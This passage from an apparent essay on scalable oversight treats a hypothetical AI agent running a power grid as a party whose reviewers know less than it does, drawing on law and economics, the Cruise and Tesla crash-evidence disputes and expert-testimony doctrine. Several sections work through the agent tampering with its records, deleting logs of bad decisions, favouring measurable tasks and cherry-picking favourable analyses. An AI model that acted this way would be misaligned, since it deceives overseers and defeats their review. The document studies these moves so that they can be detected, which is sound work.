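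The review cannot get the grid agent to spend more on care than it would cost to fake it. Suppose the agent faces a $5,000 penalty if the record shows that it left the generator off without good reason, and that making the record look better would cost it $1,500, including the risk of getting caught. If it left the generator off, it would tamper with the record, and the engineers would never learn the truth. But running the generator costs only $1,000, so the agent runs it. If tampering cost $200, the agent would leave the generator off and tamper, and raising the penalty to $50,000 would not change that unless it also made tampering more expensive.

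In *Detection Avoidance*, Sanchirico (2006) complains that the theory of law enforcement largely leaves out offenders' efforts to avoid getting caught. The models of judicial error in the previous section also omit these efforts.

Sanchirico stresses how hard it is for someone who tampers with evidence early to foresee how a court will interpret it. An executive who clears out her files before anything has gone wrong does not know which memo will matter, and she may shred one that would have cleared her. An AI agent that chooses what to log also acts before anything has gone wrong, so the same uncertainty restrains it, but less so if it can predict which readings its reviewers will ask for.

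An agent can also improve its record without falsifying anything, by shifting effort from care that leaves no trace to care that does. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed the general problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). If an employer can measure some of an agent's tasks better than others and rewards those, the agent takes attention away from the rest. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may neglect whatever the tests do not cover. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that when an important task is hard to measure, it can be better to reward the measurable ones only weakly, or to pay a fixed wage.

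Suppose a maintenance crew has 40 hours a week. Each hour of inspecting power lines prevents $300 of expected damage, and each hour of paperwork prevents $50. If the crew inspects for 30 hours and writes for 10, it prevents $9,500 of damage. Then the company starts to penalise thin paperwork, and the crew moves 20 hours from inspecting to writing. Its record looks better, but it now prevents only $4,500 of damage. A heavier penalty would make this worse, because the two tasks compete for the same hours. If the inspection instruments filled in the forms automatically, the crew could produce more paperwork only by inspecting more lines.

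### Two crashes of automated cars

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's first written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, left out the dragging, though employees already knew about it. Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million in a consent order with the regulator in September 2024. In November, as part of an agreement with federal prosecutors, it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and accepted a $500,000 fine.

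Cruise showed officials a video of the crash. The law firm it hired to investigate found that employees had played the video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned that the car dragged a pedestrian, intending to let officials see this in the video. The officials needed no special skill to recognize what was wrong with dragging a pedestrian, but they needed someone to tell them it had happened or a video that played properly.

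*Benavides v. Tesla* was a harder case. In April 2019 in Key Largo, Florida, George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. The car then assembled a "snapshot" of data on what its systems had detected and done, and sent it to Tesla.

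*Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) describes the dispute over this package. The plaintiffs began asking for crash data in May 2023. Tesla said it had searched its servers under two identification numbers, found no snapshot and concluded that the car had never sent one. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's control units from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the whole snapshot and discovered that Tesla had received it after the crash and had it on its servers all along.

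Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the expert who found the data was a self-described hacker known online as greentheonly, who needed only minutes with a copy of the control unit's contents. The car had marked its own copy of the data for deletion, as Teslas do once they have uploaded it. Tesla had proposed switching the unit on to see what it held, but greentheonly objected because that could have destroyed the data. A manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the central database. Tesla's lawyer said that the company had been "clumsy" but had hidden nothing.

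The plaintiffs asked Judge Beth Bloom to rule against Tesla outright, or at least to treat the alleged defect in Autopilot as proved. She refused because she was not persuaded that Tesla had deliberately withheld or destroyed anything, and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida noted that the burden of proving bad faith is "exceptionally high". The plaintiffs also had the data by then, three months before the trial. She found Tesla negligent and ordered it to pay what the plaintiffs had spent getting and testing the data.

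She may well have been right about Tesla's intentions, but the record would have had the same gap whether Tesla made an honest mistake or concealed the data. The plaintiffs filled the gap because the police had kept a second copy for five years and someone outside Tesla knew how to read it. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today. Even when evidence is handed over, it may be hard to use. *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case* (Bolado, 2025) reports that in a separate lawsuit a Florida state judge penalised Tesla for producing vehicle-testing documents late and in a format that made them "virtually useless".

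The recovered snapshot did not settle who was to blame for the crash. A video made from it showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away, or just under two seconds at 62 miles per hour, and planning a path straight through it. Tesla's lawyer said this proved that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road, while the plaintiffs' lawyer said it proved that the car had failed to warn him.

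In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and held it liable for about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Someone familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the data had probably had a "significant impact on the verdict", though Tesla called the dispute irrelevant when it asked for a new trial. If that is right, the jurors drew something like an adverse inference even though the judge had found no bad faith. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting it in July. *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), a case page from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which also supports Tesla, lists the appeal as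 pending.

### What greater capability adds

None of these companies had to be more capable than its judge to shape the evidence. Cruise left out a fact, and Andersen shredded documents. Judges face this kind of conduct from anyone who has something to lose and some control over the evidence, so a gap in ability does not explain all of it.

A more capable agent can, however, search through more options. Consulting 100 experts is expensive, but an AI agent can run analyses almost for free, each time changing the weather data or the model of the grid. Ten such yes-or-no choices give 1,024 analyses. If their results varied normally and independently around the truth, the most favourable would miss it by about 3.25 standard deviations on average, or by about 3.85 with 10,000 analyses. The returns diminish quickly, so going from one analysis to ten gains the agent more than going from 100 to 10,000.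 Analyses of the same night share most of their data, and therefore many of their errors, so the real gain would be smaller.

Predicting the judge more accurately may be worth more. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) returns to the prosecutor but assumes that he does not know how many defendants are guilty, only that the court convicts 40 per cent of them. In the worst case for him, each convicted defendant was only 50 per cent likely to be guilty and everyone acquitted was certainly innocent, so 20 defendants in 100 are guilty. To be sure of persuading the judge even then, his test can incriminate at most 20 of the 80 innocent defendants, or 25 per cent. If 30 per cent of defendants are actually guilty, this cautious test convicts 47.5 per cent of all defendants, compared with 60 per cent for Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, who knows what the judge believes.

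Similarly, a grid agent that knew how sure the engineers needed to be could suggest a check just strict enough to satisfy them. The engineers could prevent this by choosing the check themselves, but they would have to know enough about grids to ask for the line-failure simulation.

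## Making the party that holds the evidence explain itself

The engineers may not know which check to ask for, but they know that the agent has the logs and is seeking their approval. Those two facts help a weak judge a lot, because she can ask why the agent has not shown her the evidence instead of working out what it would show.

### What silence tells a sceptical judge

Suppose the agent's conduct on any night has a quality from 1 to 5, with each level equally likely, and its logs prove the level. The agent can withhold the logs but cannot falsify them, and it wants the highest possible mark. If the engineers see the logs, they give the agent the true level as its mark. Otherwise, they give it the average of the levels they still think possible.

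If the agent stayed silent at every level, the engineers would give it the average, 3, so at level 5 it would do better to show the logs. Once the engineers realise this, they take silence to mean levels 1 to 4, which average 2.5, so the agent also shows its logs at level 4. Silence then earns a 2, the average of levels 1 to 3, so the agent discloses at level 3. It also discloses at level 2, because silence would now earn only 1.5. At level 1 the agent gains nothing by showing its logs, but the engineers can infer the level from its silence.

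*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) and a paper by the economist Sanford Grossman from the same year gave this argument its standard form. The engineers need almost no knowledge of power grids to use it. They only have to know that the logs exist, that the agent can easily show them, and which verdict the agent wants. They also have to be sceptical of silence, because if they gave every silent agent a 3, conduct at levels 1 and 2 would be rated average.

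The argument weakens if the logs might not exist. Suppose the logging system fails on half of all nights, at random, and the engineers cannot tell when. At levels 1 and 2, the agent does better by staying silent and letting them think the system failed. The engineers know this, so they lower the mark for silence to about 2.6. That mark is too high for bad conduct and too low for an agent whose logs really did fail. If the system fails only one night in ten, the mark for silence falls to about 1.7 and the agent hides only at level 1. Scott and Triantis make the same point about trials, where a party that produces nothing may be hiding evidence or may have none.

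A judge who does not know what a well-run grid normally records has this difficulty even when the logs are complete, because she cannot tell a withheld file from one that never existed. An agent may also avoid finding things out. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, a review of this theory as it applies to markets, Milgrom (2008) asks whether sellers will test their products too little when testing is costly. The power company can reduce the problem by requiring the agent to store certain readings, since checking that a file exists takes less skill than understanding it.

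Another party with access to the evidence can also help. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that a judge may not need competition if she is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the issues and the parties' preferences. If she is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition is not generally enough, but it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

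To see why, suppose the factory's insurer also has the logs and wants the lowest possible mark, and the engineers naively go back to giving a 3 when nobody shows them the logs. The agent shows the logs at levels 4 and 5, the insurer shows them at levels 1 and 2, and at level 3 neither needs to. The engineers get every case right without suspecting anybody. If the second party were instead the agent's manufacturer, which also wants a high mark, neither would show the logs at levels 1 and 2, and adding ten more parties that want a high mark wouldn't change that.

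### Missing jewels and missing data

Courts can also draw an adverse inference against a party that fails to produce evidence. The classic example is *Armory v Delamirie*, an English case of 1722 whose short report Sterling Law reproduces. A chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop to learn what it was. The apprentice pretended to weigh it and took out the stones. The boy refused the goldsmith's offer of three halfpence, and the apprentice gave him back the empty socket. At the trial, people in the trade testified to what the finest jewel that fitted the socket would be worth. The Chief Justice told the jury to award that sum unless the goldsmith produced the jewel and showed that it was of lower quality.

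Under the disclosure argument, a silent party gets the worst verdict consistent with the known facts, and the goldsmith got that verdict. The jurors never had to value the missing jewel. They knew that it existed, and they could tell its size from the socket. Legal Action Group's *Desert island judgments* finds essentially the same rationale in the modern duty of candour, under which courts expect public authorities to disclose the relevant facts when someone challenges their decisions.

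US federal courts are more lenient about lost computer data. Since December 2015, Civil Rule 37(e) has applied when a party should have preserved data for a lawsuit but lost them because it did not take reasonable steps, and nobody can restore or replace them. If the loss harms the other side, the court may do no more than is necessary to cure the harm (*Amended Rule 37(e)*). According to the summary in Florida Justice's *FRCP 37 Discovery Sanctions*, a court must find that the party intended to deprive the other side of the data before it can presume the data were unfavourable, tell the jury so or dismiss the case.

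Several federal appeals courts had previously allowed an adverse inference for negligence in at least some circumstances. *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the journal *Judicature*, points out that the new rule changed this only for electronic data, so a party that carelessly loses a physical object may still fare worse than one that carelessly loses electronic records. *The Ubiquitous Role of the Specific "Intent to Deprive" Requirement* (Allman, 2024) describes the aim as a uniform standard.

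Requiring intent makes some sense, since data lost by accident could have helped either side. But intent is hard to prove, as the plaintiffs in *Benavides v. Tesla* found, and a judge who sees many cases from one agent may not need to prove it each time. Suppose 30 per cent of the grid agent's decisions are bad, accidents wipe 5 per cent of all logs, and the agent deletes half of the surviving logs of bad decisions. About 19 per cent of logs will then be missing, and 82 per cent of those will belong to bad decisions. Engineers who know how often logs are lost by accident can see that far too many are missing without establishing what happened on any particular night. A court hearing a single case usually cannot make that comparison.

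Rule 37(e) also requires the judge to decide whether the party took reasonable steps to preserve its data. This is usually easier than judging how someone ran a grid, because ordinary firms also make backups. However, the rule covers only lost data, so an agent that never recorded the line's temperature has not violated it.

### Accidents that speak for themselves

Under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), an accident alone can be enough to require the defendant to explain it. In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from the upper floor of a Liverpool dealer's premises onto a man walking past. Although the man could not say how it had happened, the Court of Exchequer allowed his claim. It reasoned that a barrel does not roll out of a warehouse unless somebody has been careless, and it left the dealer to prove otherwise.

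How strongly an accident suggests carelessness depends on how much more likely carelessness makes the accident. Suppose the people in charge are careless one day in twenty. If carelessness makes a falling barrel 100 times as likely, there is an 84 per cent chance that someone was careless when a barrel falls. If carelessness makes a blackout only two and a half times as likely, a blackout raises the chance from 5 per cent to just 12 per cent. Most people have a rough idea of the figure for barrels, but judges who do not know the figure for blackouts cannot tell whether a blackout is enough to infer carelessness, and they may assume that it is because the damage was large.

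The Supreme Court of California extended the doctrine in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944). Joseph Ybarra went into hospital to have his appendix removed and woke with a pain near his shoulder, which got worse until he lost much of the use of the arm. He had been unconscious, so he could not say which of several doctors and nurses had hurt him. The court held that everyone who had charge of him during that time could be required to explain what they did. At the new trial, the doctors and nurses who testified said they had seen nothing that could have caused the injury. The trial judge found against them anyway, and a higher court upheld his decision in 1949. Ybarra got compensation, but the threat of liability never produced an explanation, and some of those who paid may not have known what caused the injury.

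### Burdens of proof set by contract

Parties who expect this kind of dispute can agree in advance on who will have to persuade the judge. Scott and Triantis show how much this matters with *Frigaliment*, in which a buyer ordered "chicken" and received lower-grade fowl than it wanted. The buyer said the word meant only young broilers, and the seller said it meant any chicken. The court could not tell which meaning they had intended, and the buyer lost because it had accepted the birds and then sued. If it had rejected them and waited for the seller to sue for the price, the same doubt might have counted against the seller.

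Economists often recommend placing the burden of proof on the better-informed party, whose silence is then more informative. Scott and Triantis note that courts do not consistently do this. People injured in accidents generally have to prove that the defendant was careless, although the defendant knows more about what happened.

Real contracts sometimes put the burden of proof on the party that knows less. Companies often promise to cover their directors' legal costs and losses if the directors acted in good faith. In one database, Scott and Triantis counted 51 such agreements that presume good faith, 38 that put the burden of proof on the company and 134 that require "clear and convincing" evidence instead of a balance of probabilities. A director who had to prove her good faith might avoid risks that the company wants her to take. Scott and Triantis also suspect that some companies use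 these terms to get around a legal ban on covering directors who acted in bad faith.

They give a numerical example of how the burden of proof can discourage good conduct. An agent can perform a contract for $100 or pay $105 in damages, and proving that she performed would cost her another $10. If the other party bears the burden and knows that she performed, it does not sue, so she performs and saves $5. If she bears the burden, performing costs her $110, so she is better off breaking the contract. Raising the damages to $120 would restore her incentive to perform, if she can pay them. The problem grows with the gap between agent and judge, because a judge who knows little about the work needs a longer and more expensive explanation.

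### Two proposals for AI developers

Two legal scholars have recently proposed making it easier to bring AI developers before a jury. In *Byrne*, the victim didn't have to know how the warehouse worked. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), an article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, proposes similar help for people harmed by foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots and many AI agents. Under its proposed malfunction doctrine, an injured person who shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it was careful.

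Ramakrishnan suggests defining a malfunction either as behaviour that would be a serious legal wrong if a human did it, such as a crime, or as behaviour that violates a clear expectation of safety. A model that encourages a user to commit suicide would meet both definitions. He argues that such behaviour is strong evidence of negligence, because the developer either failed to take a precaution that would have revealed the risk or released the model knowing about it. American courts already make a similar inference about ordinary products that plainly malfunction.

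The doctrine would also reduce the need for expert witnesses, who may be hard to find. Many organisations that independently test AI models rely on former employees of the leading developers, some of whom probably still own shares in those companies. The organisations also need the developers' permission to use the models. One objection is that plaintiffs who can win without proving fault will do less to uncover how a developer behaved. Ramakrishnan replies that people with good claims should not have to pay for investigations that benefit everyone else, and that the first lawsuits over chatbots already make detailed allegations about rushed safety testing.

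The proposal works best when an outsider can recognise the bad behaviour, as with the falling barrel. It would probably not help the engineers, because moving power from one line to another is neither a crime nor an obvious failure. A blackout might violate an expectation of safety if the company had promised no blackouts, but the company only told its agent to take reasonable steps.

Ramakrishnan also warns that liability discourages developers from looking for risks, since their own test results can become evidence against them. A developer that runs a model on its own servers, for example, can log how people use it. If it instead lets anyone download the model, a victim will find it harder to prove that an attacker used that model, so the riskier release may bring less liability. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would in some ways make the problem worse, because the developer could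 no longer use its testing as proof of care. He concludes that courts cannot solve the problem alone and that the law should require developers to investigate risks before anyone gets hurt, with independent parties checking that they do.

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) deals with an earlier stage of a lawsuit. In some American states, courts dismiss a negligence claim before it reaches a jury if they think the defendant could not have foreseen the harm. Abungu imagines an AI agent that schedules operations at a hospital and wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies as a result. The developer could argue that nobody would have predicted this particular error. Abungu proposes that courts treat any personal injury from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of an autonomous agent as foreseeable at this stage. The jury would still decide whether the developer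 had been careless and whether that carelessness had caused the death.

Abungu justifies this by arguing that AI systems are opaque because developers choose accuracy over simpler designs that people can understand. American courts have sometimes shifted the burden of proof to defendants whose own conduct left the plaintiff without evidence. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), which Abungu cites, a father and son drowned in a motel pool. The motel had no warning sign and no lifeguard, and without a lifeguard, nobody saw how they died. The court made the motel prove that its failure had not caused the deaths.

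The comparison is only partly right. The motel could have hired a lifeguard and still had a pool, whereas the simpler designs Abungu mentions, such as decision trees, cannot do most of what an advanced agent does. Abungu concedes that they are often less accurate but says the trade-off is still the developer's choice. That seems a fair reason for the developer to bear more of the risk. But shifting the risk does not make the system easier to understand, and the jury still has to decide whether the design and testing were reasonable. Abungu answers that juries have long decided scientific cases and do not need certainty to do so.

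### Advocates and neutral experts

If the agent's explanation is not enough, the judge can get information from someone else. In *Advocates* (1999), the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole explain why two partisans may serve her better than one neutral investigator. They assume that she can't see how hard anyone searched and can make pay depend only on the final decision, which is realistic for a judge who doesn't understand the work.

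Suppose the engineers can reward the agent's operator, penalise it or do nothing. Searching for evidence in the operator's favour and searching for evidence against it each cost $1,000 and succeed 40 per cent of the time. If both searches succeed, the findings cancel out and the engineers do nothing, as they would if neither did. The engineers hire one investigator and pay a fee only if they reward or penalise the operator. Searching one side gives the investigator a 40 per cent chance of the fee, and searching both raises it only to 48 per cent, because a second discovery can cancel the first. The fee must therefore be at least $12,500 to make the second search worthwhile, and at that fee the engineers pay an average of $6,000 for $2,000 worth of work.

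If two advocates are each paid only when the decision goes their way, neither can win without searching. Each has a 24 per cent chance of finding something while the other finds nothing, so a fee of about $4,170 is enough to make searching worthwhile, and the two together cost $2,000 on average. If each search succeeded at least half the time, a single investigator would not search both sides for any fee of this kind.

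Advocates also have a reason to hide what they find. Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, show that an adviser whose opinion differs more from the judge's will work harder to gather information but reveal less of it. Palumbo, in *Decision Rules and Optimal Delegation of Information Acquisition*, likewise finds that parties with opposing interests guard against abusive decisions but also manipulate information. Opponents can expose each other's omissions only if they can find them. Suppose the factory's insurer has no logs of its own and can prove bad conduct only one time in four. If the engineers assume conduct was average whenever no one offers proof, they will judge three quarters of the bad decisions to be average.

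An insurer would have trouble hiring anyone who could keep up with the grid agent, for much the same reasons Ramakrishnan gives for the shortage of experts on AI. Another AI system might be able to, which is the idea behind debate. But if that system came from the same developer or was trained on the same data, it might share the agent's blind spots, and the engineers could mistake its lack of objections for agreement.

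American federal judges can also appoint a neutral expert under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The expert reports to both sides, and each side can question her in court and still call its own witnesses. Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging surveyed federal trial judges for the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, and published the results in 1993. Only about a fifth of the judges who replied had ever appointed such an expert, and roughly half of those had done so just once. Most respondents still thought the procedure could be useful. They said they rarely used it because few cases needed it, they were reluctant to interfere with the parties' presentation of the case, and it was hard to see the need early enough and find someone suitable.

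When judges did appoint an expert, the outcome was nearly always consistent with the expert's advice. The expert may have been right, but a judge who cannot follow the subject has little basis for disagreeing, so the expert may in effect decide the case. A judge who does not understand the field may also not realise that help is needed or know whom to ask.

Some courts instead question the parties' experts together, a practice developed in Australia and often called "hot-tubbing". The experts usually meet before the hearing and write down where they agree and disagree. They then testify side by side, answering the judge's questions and responding to each other. In the grid case, the experts who put the risk of a blackout at 1 per cent and 0.4 per cent might find that they differ only about how much heat the line could take. The engineers would still have to settle that question, but it is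 much narrower than whether the agent behaved reasonably, and they might be able to test it. Joint questioning also makes bluffing riskier, because another expert can object at once, but it does not help when both experts make the same mistake.

### Good decisions that are hard to explain

The disclosure argument depends on the judge being able to understand the evidence once she has it. Suppose the engineers can tell only whether a set of logs belongs to levels 1 and 2 or to levels 3 to 5. They give the agent a 4 for any set in levels 3 to 5, so the agent has no reason to go above level 3.

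A duty to explain improves conduct only if good decisions are easier to defend than bad ones. Scott and Triantis note that the rules of evidence tend to make lying more expensive than telling the truth, and that making the better-informed party produce more evidence may widen that gap. They also note that this party can often misrepresent the facts more cheaply than its opponent can. An AI agent that writes persuasively might defend a bad decision about as easily as a good one, in which case the burden of proof would do little to distinguish the two.

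Even an honest agent may have to avoid good decisions that it cannot explain. Suppose it can keep the grid stable each night by running the standby generator for $1,000 or by balancing the load in a new way that is just as safe and costs $100. The engineers review its choice every night. They always accept the generator, but they can follow the agent's explanation of the new method only half the time, and they impose a $5,000 penalty when they can't. The new method then costs the agent $2,600 a night on average, so it runs the generator. It would switch only if the engineers rejected fewer than 18 per cent of its explanations. If they reviewed only one night in a hundred, the new method would cost $125 a night on average, so the agent would use it even though the engineers still could not follow half of its explanations.

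The reviews therefore cost the company $900 a night in wasted fuel. The company might still think this worth paying, because it has only the agent's word that the new method is safe.

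## How courts choose between experts they cannot follow

The power company could ask an outside expert whether the agent's new method is safe. If it asks two, and one approves while the other calls the method reckless, its engineers have to decide which to believe. They would not have needed outside advice if they understood load balancing about as well as the experts do, but they would need that understanding to choose between the two on the merits.

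Learned Hand described this problem in *Historical and Practical Considerations Regarding Expert Testimony* (1901), which he wrote as a lawyer, long before he became a judge and decided *Carroll Towing*. An ordinary witness tells jurors what she saw, while an expert tells them something general, such as how a poison acts on the body, which they then apply to the case. When two experts disagree about a general truth, the jurors have to choose between claims that rest on experience they lack, even though courts call experts because jurors are "incompetent for such a task". Hand thought that jurors who hear experts disagree are as badly off as jurors who hear none. He wanted a neutral board of experts to advise them, an early version of the court-appointed experts whom judges now rarely use.

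### What a novice can go on

Hand's conclusion is too strong if people can sometimes tell which expert is better without following the dispute, as they try to do when choosing between two doctors. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five sources of evidence a novice might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

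Goldman distinguishes esoteric statements, which only someone with expertise can check, from exoteric ones, which anyone can check. Most of what an expert says in support of her view is esoteric, so her arguments give a novice limited help. A novice can still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other keeps ignoring them, and Goldman counts this as indirect evidence that the first knows more. He also warns that quick, smooth answers may come from practice at speaking.

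The agreement of other experts adds evidence only if they have thought about the question themselves. Suppose each expert gets questions of this kind right 70 per cent of the time, and the novice starts with no opinion. If three experts reach the same answer independently, it is about 93 per cent likely to be right. If two of them repeat what the first one said, it is still only 70 per cent likely. Goldman points out that partial independence adds some evidence, but it may add very little. If a follower copies the first expert 80 per cent of the time and otherwise thinks for herself, nine or ten such followers add as much evidence as one independent expert.

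Credentials are a similar kind of evidence, since a degree or a licence records the opinion of people who examined the expert. A novice can more easily understand interests and biases, because anyone can see why a witness who owns shares in a company might favour it. But this evidence doesn't help a novice choose between experts when everybody in the field has the same bias, and the field's agreement is then worth less too.

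Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. A novice who cannot judge an expert's claim when it is made can sometimes check it later, he argues, because a statement can start out esoteric and become exoteric. Only an astronomer can work out that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a certain date in 2130, but on that date anyone there will be able to see whether she was right. If she has often been right before, the novice has a good reason to trust her and some reason to trust the people she trained.

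### Whether the choice is arbitrary

The legal philosopher Scott Brewer had already argued in *Scientific Expert Testimony and Intellectual Due Process* (1998) that this sort of evidence is not good enough for a court. When scientists disagree, he argues, a lay judge or juror does not know enough to second-guess the science well. Looking for contradictions may not help her, because the experts may both be consistent. A confident manner proves little, since lawyers look for witnesses who have one. Credentials lead to a regress, because when both experts have good ones, she must either know the field well enough to judge whose are better or ask a third expert, whose credentials raise the same question.

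Brewer concludes that a judge who does not understand the aims and methods of a science has no justified basis for choosing between its experts, so her choice is arbitrary even if it happens to be right. He thinks the losing party is entitled to more than an arbitrary choice, and calls this entitlement "intellectual due process". His remedy is for the same person to have both the legal authority to decide and the scientific training to understand the evidence.

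Gustavo Ribeiro replied in *No Need to Toss a Coin* (2013) that a lay judge can have good reasons for preferring one expert without the understanding that Brewer requires. This seems right in general. Suppose that when two engineers disagree, the one whose past predictions were more accurate is right 65 times in 100. A judge who always sides with that engineer will decide 65 of those cases correctly, compared with 50 by tossing a coin. The judge can also explain the choice to the loser, although the explanation will be about the engineers' past accuracy rather than the engineering.

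Brewer's worry is more serious in a lawsuit than in ordinary life, though, because the parties know what impresses the judge. If she is known to favour distinguished professors or confident witnesses, each side will hire one, and she can no longer use those traits to tell who is right. Because parties search for favourable experts, as described earlier, a witness may also be distinguished and sincere but unrepresentative of the field. The judge's best reasons for believing an expert are those that a party cannot easily buy, and a record of correct predictions is harder to buy than a confident manner.

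### From general acceptance to the judge's own opinion

American courts first tried to avoid the problem by relying on agreement among experts. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a defendant in a murder case offered the results of an early lie detector that measured blood pressure. The appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld the trial judge's refusal to admit them and said that a scientific technique must have gained general acceptance in its field. Under this test, a judge only has to find the right field and ask what its members think. But the choice of field can decide the outcome, since people who make their living from a technique generally accept it. The test also excludes good work that is too new to have gained general acceptance.

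In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence had replaced the *Frye* test of general acceptance in federal courts. Two boys had been born with malformed limbs after their mothers took Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. The manufacturer's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients, and none had found that the drug caused such defects. The families' eight experts relied on animal experiments, the drug's chemical structure and a reanalysis of the published data. The lower courts had rejected this evidence because the methods were not generally accepted.

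The Supreme Court told trial judges to decide for themselves whether an expert's reasoning is scientifically valid and relevant to the case. It suggested that they consider whether the theory is testable and has been tested, whether it has passed peer review, how often the technique gives wrong results, what standards control its use, and whether scientists generally accept it. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who dissented in part, said he did not know what "falsifiability" meant and suspected that some trial judges would not know either.

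Most of the factors fall under Goldman's headings. Peer review and general acceptance are forms of agreement, and an error rate is a track record. A theory must be testable to have a track record, because no result could count as a failure for an untestable one. However, a judge can use these factors as outside signs of quality only if someone else has tested the method and measured its errors. If nobody has, she has to assess the method directly, which Hand thought a layperson could not do.

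The case returned to the Ninth Circuit in 1995. Judge Alex Kozinski wrote that he and his colleagues were "largely untrained in science and certainly no match for any of the witnesses", yet they had to decide whether the witnesses' proposed testimony was good science. He added his own factor, whether the experts had developed their opinions in research they were already doing or expressly for the lawsuit. None of the families' experts had studied Bendectin's effects before the litigation or published their conclusions in a scientific journal. A judge can use this evidence about the experts' interests without knowing any pharmacology.

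Kozinski also asked whether the testimony would prove enough if it were true, a question that takes only arithmetic to answer. Suppose 10 babies in 10,000 have a defect when their mothers do not take the drug, and 15 do when they take it. Then 10 of the 15 would have had the defect anyway, so the chance that the drug caused any particular case is one third. The chance exceeds one half only if the drug more than doubles the risk. Nearly all of the families' experts would say only that Bendectin could cause defects. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the manufacturer again.

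Two later Supreme Court cases gave trial judges more duties and more discretion. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer blamed chemicals called PCBs, and his experts relied partly on a study in which infant mice developed tumours after massive doses. The Court said that a judge may exclude an expert's opinion when the gap between the data and the conclusion is too great. It also told appeals courts to overturn such rulings only for an abuse of discretion, so two judges can reach opposite conclusions about the same science and both be upheld.

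*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty from science to all technical and specialised testimony. An engineer planned to testify that a defective tyre had caused a fatal blowout. He checked the tyre by sight and touch for four signs that the owner had driven on it while it was underinflated, and inferred a defect if he found fewer than two. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude his testimony. It said that an expert must be as rigorous in court as experts in the field are in their ordinary work, and that the *Daubert* factors may or may not suit a particular case. An engineer testifying about the grid agent would have to meet this standard of rigour. The standard is reasonable, but the judge has to learn how rigorous good engineers are, probably from engineers themselves.

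Evidence Rule 702, which governs expert testimony, incorporated these requirements in 2000. The expert's knowledge must help, she must have enough facts or data, her principles and methods must be reliable, and she must have applied them reliably. An amendment that took effect in December 2023 added to the text that the party calling her must persuade the judge that each requirement is more likely than not met. Judge Jesse Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that many courts had treated these requirements as questions about how much weight the evidence deserved, which the jury could settle.

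Suppose a judge thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that an expert applied her method reliably, but can see how a reasonable juror might put it above 50. A court that left the question to the jury would let the expert testify, but under the amended text the judge has to exclude her. The amendment therefore gives more weight to the judge's own opinion of the method.

### How judges and jurors perform

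In interviews for *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001), Sophia Gatowski and colleagues asked a representative sample of 400 state trial judges to explain how they would use each *Daubert* factor. Only 5 per cent showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, and only 4 per cent of error rates. The judges did better on peer review and general acceptance, which they could treat as facts about what other people think. They still strongly supported their role as gatekeepers.

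A survey may underestimate judges, because in a real case the lawyers would explain what an error rate is. But those lawyers want to win, and error rates are easy to misread. Suppose a test for dangerous nights on the grid is wrong 5 per cent of the time, on dangerous and safe nights alike, and one night in 100 is dangerous. The test will flag about six nights in 100, and only one of the six will be dangerous. A judge who hears "5 per cent error rate" and concludes that a flagged night is 95 per cent likely to be dangerous overestimates the probability by a factor of six.

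For *The Effects of Peer Review and Evidence Quality on Judge Evaluations of Psychological Science* (2000), Margaret Bull Kovera and Bradley McAuliff sent 144 Florida judges a summary of a sexual harassment case in which a psychologist wanted to testify about an experiment. Some judges read about a sound experiment, and others read about a version with no control group, with a confound (a second difference between the groups that could explain the result) or with an experimenter who might have influenced the participants. The researchers also varied whether a journal had published the work after peer review. Neither the flaws nor the peer review significantly affected whether the judges would admit the testimony.

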